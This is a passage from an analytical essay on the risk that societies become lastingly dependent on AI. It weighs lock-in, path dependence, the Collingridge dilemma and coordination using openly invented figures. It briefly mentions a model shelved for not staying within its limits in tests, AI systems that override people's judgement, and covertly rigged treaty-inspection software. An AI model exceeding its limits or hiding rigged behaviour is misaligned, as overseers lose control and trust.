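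The philosopher William MacAskill and two colleagues offer a way to combine such quantities. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider an event that brings about or prolongs some state of affairs. If that state lasts for a time T and contributes a total value V, they define:

Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

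ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Multiplying the three terms gives ΔV, the event's total effect.

Suppose a purchasing law leaves a country dependent on one AI system for 100 years, but the country would have been dependent for 75 years without the law. Persistence is 100 years, and contingency is 0.25 because the law added 25 of those years. If significance is 2 units of harm a year, the law does 100 × 0.25 × 2 = 50 units of harm. Multiplying 2 units by all 100 years would give 200, four times the harm the law caused.

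MacAskill and colleagues also describe a version with four quantities, in which probability is a separate factor and contingency is the sum of the proportional changes that an action makes to the other three. A reform that made dependence 2 per cent less likely, 5 per cent less harmful and 10 per cent shorter would reduce the expected harm by about 16 per cent. (Adding the changes gives 17 per cent, but addition is exact only for very small changes.) People who cannot prevent dependence may therefore still do a lot of good by making it easier to end.

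Multiplying the average harm per year from dependence by its average duration underestimates the expected total harm if worse kinds of dependence also tend to last longer. For example, suppose there is an even chance of mild dependence, which does 1 unit of harm a year for 10 years, and severe dependence, which does 9 units a year for 190 years. The average harm is 5 units a year and the average duration is 100 years, which gives a product of 500 units, but the expected harm is 860. Dependence on AI could follow this pattern, since people who have lost the power to object may be both worse off and less able to get out.

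### Futures that people want, impose or cannot escape

How bad lasting dependence would be depends partly on who wants it. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential and lists three kinds: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

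The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* explains that Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Most people want a desired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and nobody wants an undesired one.

A world that nobody wants could still last. In an example from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everybody hates the system, but anyone who stops alone will die. Competition could produce a less absurd version if every country preferred that people keep control of AI but feared falling behind. An enforced dystopia needs a group that benefits, such as a government that keeps its citizens dependent on a system it controls.

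The entry's example of a desired dystopia comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People hand more and more of the world's activity to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. The economy flourishes, and the machines may insist that their lives are worth living, but nobody is left to enjoy anything. A desired dystopia could arise because technology was so capable that people saw no reason to do without it, or because commercial incentives led companies to train their products to be wanted. We therefore can't infer the cause from the kind of dystopia.

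The three kinds of dystopia would probably last for different lengths of time. People in an undesired one would welcome a way to stop together, while people in an enforced one would face opponents if they tried to stop. A desired one would be the happiest of the three but could be the hardest to end, because the people in it would not try to leave.

Most dependence would be nothing like a dystopia, though what counts as a dystopia depends on the moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might count even a permanently comfortable world as one if a vastly better world had been possible.

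### Three diagnoses with invented numbers

Suppose a government wants to estimate the chance that its country will become dependent on AI and stay that way for centuries. It is unsure whether technology, domestic institutions or international competition would be the main cause. It gives each diagnosis a credence, meaning its degree of confidence that the diagnosis is right. It also considers a package of reforms, which it could adopt alone or together with every other country. All the numbers are invented:

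| Diagnosis | Credence | Chance of dependence, no reform | If one country reforms | If all countries reform | Chance that dependence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Institutions | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Competition | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

If technology is the cause, the chance of lasting dependence without reform is 0.80 × 0.6, or 0.48. It is 0.10 if institutions are the cause and 0.40 if competition is. Weighting these by the credences gives an overall chance of 0.296. The next table shows how much each diagnosis contributes to that figure and to the benefit of reform:

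| Diagnosis | Contribution to the risk | Reduction if one country reforms | Reduction if all countries reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Institutions | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Competition | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.296 | 0.042 | 0.122 |

Lasting dependence is most likely if technology is the cause, and reform then does almost nothing to prevent it. If institutions are the cause, lasting dependence is much less likely, and reform halves the chance of it. The possibility that competition is the cause contributes four times as much to the risk as the possibility that institutions are, but a government acting alone can expect to gain as much from reform in either case.

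The person who thinks lasting dependence is most likely may also have the least reason to support reform. Someone who gave technology a credence of 0.8, and the other two explanations 0.1 each, would put the chance of lasting dependence at 0.434. But she would expect reform by every country to lower that chance by only 0.040, a third of what the government expects. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* measures the tractability of a danger in the same way, as the difference between the risk with no effort and the risk with the best effort people could reasonably make. The danger Assadi studies is that competition will produce a future almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi adds that this danger looks greatest on views of history that leave decision-makers little influence. People who hold those views should also doubt that they can prevent it.

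The gloomy diagnosis is still useful. The reforms in the example change only whether dependence begins. If dependence is nearly certain to begin, a government should look for ways to make it less harmful or easier to end, which the example has so far left out.

### Whether institutional causes are easy to undo

The low risk from institutions in the example depends on the assumption that the dependence they cause has only a 20 per cent chance of lasting. Economists who study path dependence have given reasons to doubt that people can easily reverse an arrangement just because they made it.

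The historian Paul David started the debate in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) by asking why people still typed on a keyboard layout from the 1870s. He thought that the later Dvorak layout was faster, but that typists had already trained on QWERTY and employers had bought machines to suit them. Each new QWERTY typist made the layout more attractive to employers, and retraining everyone would have been expensive.

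W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). To illustrate his reasoning, suppose hospitals choose between two record systems, A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half the hospitals think A is 5 points better, and the other half think B is. Each earlier customer makes a system 1 point more useful, because more staff know it and more suppliers support it. If A happens to get 6 customers ahead, even a hospital that prefers B will choose A, and so will every hospital after it. A different order could have given B the whole market. The winner might also be the system that would serve hospitals worse if both had the same number of customers.

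Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the Dvorak layout was poor. Much of it came from a wartime US Navy study whose methods they criticised, and a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if switching were worth the cost, somebody could profit by arranging it. In a later paper they distinguished between outcomes that merely last, those that people regret only with hindsight, and those that people could have avoided at the time because they knew of a better alternative. Only the last kind is evidence that markets fail to correct known mistakes, and they thought convincing examples were rare.

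They are probably right about keyboards, but their argument depends on someone being able to profit from the switch. The maker of a better keyboard can sell it, but a company that sells AI has nothing to gain by selling its customers the ability to manage without it. A bank might pay to keep its own staff in practice, but not to maintain the skills of a whole profession, because its rivals could hire from it too. Market pressure is therefore more likely to free people from a bad supplier than from dependence on AI itself.

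If dependence caused by institutions had a 60 per cent chance of lasting instead of 20 per cent, the overall risk in the example would rise from 0.296 to 0.376. The benefit of reform by one country would almost double, from 0.042 to 0.082. A government that attributes dependence to institutions can therefore take comfort only if it also has evidence that those institutions are easy to change. If they are hard to change, it has more reason to act before dependence sets in.

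### How AI could make institutions last longer

What institutions do may matter in the very long run, even though empires fall and each generation rejects some of its parents' values. MacAskill defends this view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but still ends up in one slot.

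Rulers have lost control of the future mainly because they died, could not determine their successors' values, and faced rebels, rivals and unexpected inventions. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any human work, could remove many of these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and keep copies in several places. The government could run the original copy from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose. MacAskill likens this to having James Madison and Alexander Hamilton return to decide what the American constitution means.

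He also thinks that a group could begin with modest power and extend it. A government that was secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first five periods, which total 310 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved with each period, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

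MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century. The argument depends on AI companies learning to make systems that keep a fixed purpose for centuries. This remains far off, since OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its limits during tests, but recent progress has been so fast that it may not stay that way.

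Most of these mechanisms involve rulers who set out to keep power, but dependence can also grow gradually without a plan. Nobody at the Finnish firm tried to keep the accountants dependent. An agency that outsources its decisions for ten years and lets its experts go will find it harder to leave when the contract ends, and may then sign another for twenty years. Each contract makes the next more likely, much as delegation and lost skill reinforce each other in Huang and Vishnoi's model. A future government could still choose to hire and train experts again, unless rulers or machines could stop it.

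MacAskill's argument also makes it harder to separate institutional causes of dependence from technological ones. An ordinary constitution lasts only as long as people keep obeying and enforcing it. If AGI enforced it, the choice of rules would still be political, but technology would be the reason nobody could change them. Dependence could then begin for institutional reasons and last as long as dependence caused by technology.

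### The Collingridge dilemma

If early action is more effective, governments need to know early what to do. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually cannot know this. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. Collingridge noted, for example, that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from the roads. By the time people know the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

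Dependence on AI fits this pattern closely. Most experiments on lost skill tested people within minutes of removing the AI. It will take decades to learn how well doctors who trained with AI from the beginning perform without it. By then, many of the doctors who trained without AI, and who are best able to teach the older skills, will have retired.

Late action is still possible despite the dilemma, but it can be slow. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to use it in ordinary cars stopped only in 2021, even though refiners could make a substitute and drivers did not have to relearn anything. People who depend on AI for their own reasoning would have no ready substitute and would have to relearn how to reason without it.

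Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. A government could follow this advice without predicting which form of dependence will be harmful. It would avoid twenty-year contracts, insist that agencies can export their records, and occasionally test whether staff can work without the system, as described at the start of this report.

Waiting could still be sensible if early reforms were costly and better evidence would soon arrive. Davidson makes a case for leaving much of the work until people understand the problem better. In the invented example, though, knowing the cause would change the decision mainly if the cause were technology, since reform has a substantial effect under the other two diagnoses. By waiting, the government would have only a one-in-five chance of saving the cost of a nearly useless reform, and if it waited too long it might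 lose most of the benefit of a useful one.

### If future people are content

People in the future may be glad to depend on AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. People today do memorise less, but they would not give up writing to remember more. Perhaps people in 2200 will be just as unwilling to give up AI to regain independent judgement, and perhaps nobody alive now is entitled to overrule them.

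People's contentment with their dependence would often be good evidence that it was harmless, but much weaker evidence if the dependence had produced the contentment. MacAskill's essay describes a dictatorship whose citizens sincerely support it because their rulers designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a culture in which AI systems reliably override people's judgement and values, and turn people into passive consumers. Citizens of either society might say they were happy, but they would have said so whatever their society was like.

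It would therefore help to know whether people had tried the alternative and could still choose it. In the search-engine experiment, for example, some Google users had been loyal without knowing how good the alternative was. A society that keeps some schools, clinics and offices running with little AI would have better grounds for saying it prefers AI, because its members could compare the two.

If people who are well informed about their dependence are content with it, that is a reason to think it would be less bad. Contentment, whether informed or not, is also a reason to expect dependence to last longer, because people rarely try to end an arrangement they like.

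The objection also applies to some remedies, because people today could make mistakes permanent by forcing their own idea of human control on later generations. MacAskill raises a similar worry about designing future people or AI systems to share present values, because moral progress may depend on new generations who think differently. A rule that later legislators can repeal is safer in this respect than one that an AI system enforces indefinitely.

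### If nobody can know the probabilities

Nobody has measured how likely dependence is to last for centuries, and the figures in the example could all be badly wrong. Thorstad (2021) raises a more general version of this worry in *The scope of longtermism*. Thorstad defines longtermism as the view that in a large class of decisions, the best thing people can do is whatever is best for the long-term future. Thorstad argues that this class may be smaller than many longtermists suppose, because features of probability and rational choice limit how often long-term effects should dominate a decision.

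MacAskill and colleagues answer doubts about precision by arguing that even rough estimates can be informative when the options differ by several orders of magnitude. That is a good defence of comparing a typical charity project with preventing a nuclear war, but it does not help much here. In the example, reform by one country lowers the risk by between 0.012 and 0.05, depending on which diagnosis is right, and joint reform lowers it by between 0.012 and 0.25. Errors in the estimates could easily be larger than these differences, so such figures are not a sound basis for ranking remedies with similar estimated effects.

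The numbers still help identify which disagreements matter. Reform helps at least slightly under all three diagnoses, so a government could adopt a cheap reform without settling the cause of dependence. It would need to settle the cause before adopting an expensive reform, which might be worth its cost for a reduction of 0.05 but not for 0.012. The calculation also shows that two people can agree that dependence is likely but disagree about reform because only one of them expects other countries to join in.

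A more serious problem is that a reform could do harm. Green's work on human oversight showed how a rule meant to restrain algorithms can make people more willing to accept bad ones. The invented figures leave out the chance that reform backfires, which a realistic estimate would have to include.

Many precautions are justified by their near-term benefits alone. A hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice can go on reading scans if its supplier fails next month. The hospital has this reason even if Thorstad is right that long-term effects should rarely decide what people do. Uncertainty about distant centuries is a much stronger objection to sacrifices that would bring benefits only then.

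### What each diagnosis recommends

MacAskill's follow-up, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), suggests concrete actions but cautions that nobody has vetted them deeply. The same is true of most proposals for preventing lasting dependence on AI. Each diagnosis still points to a different place to start:

| Main cause | Where to start | What it would mainly change | Main weakness |
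|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Designs that leave users part of the work, and fallbacks for when AI fails | How bad dependence is and how long it lasts | Users can switch to a product that does everything |
| Commercial incentives | Limits on lock-in contracts, and pay that does not depend on keeping users engaged | How likely dependence is | An honest and useful product can still displace practice |
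| Organisations and law | Paid practice without AI, and liability rules that reward independent judgement | How likely dependence is and how long it lasts | Managers cut the practice when budgets are tight |
| Competition | Agreements between firms or countries | How likely dependence is | Members may cheat, and others may refuse to join |

Preserved skills and fallbacks have an advantage when the cause of dependence is uncertain, because they can help people recover whatever the cause. If they reduced by a quarter the chance that dependence lasts under every diagnosis, the overall risk in the example would fall by 0.074, more than the 0.042 that the government could achieve with the reforms alone. If technology were the cause, skills and fallbacks would reduce the risk ten times as much as the reforms would.

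That estimate is optimistic about competition. A country that pays thousands of doctors and engineers to practise without AI bears a cost its rivals avoid, and may stop for the same reason it adopted AI. If fallbacks did nothing under the competition diagnosis, they would lower the risk by only 0.034, slightly less than the reforms would, though a government could adopt both.

If competition is the main cause of dependence, much more depends on whether countries act together. Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government could forbid harmful practices, countries could coordinate without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a country could safely ignore its rivals. If none of these happens, Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could choose their future. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government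 at 0.8, the chance of no strong coordination without one at 0.7, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent at 0.6. They would then have to accept at least about a 34 per cent chance of a future that almost nobody chose.

Coordination requires countries to check that others are keeping their promises, and AI may make this easier or harder. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would look honest to expert readers but secretly accept fake warheads. The winner did this by changing how much of the measurement data the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Countries that built a shared AI system to enforce a treaty would face the same danger in a far more complicated program.

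A body strong enough to enforce a treaty on everyone might also become a tyranny, and its subjects would find it hard to remove because there would be no rival states left to copy or flee to. Suppose an agreement by every country delivered the full reduction of 0.122 but carried a 5 per cent chance of producing a lasting tyranny three times as bad as dependence on AI. The expected harm from tyranny would be 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, which is larger than 0.122, so the agreement would do more harm than good. For this reason, Assadi suggests that coordination between independent states may be more promising than world government.
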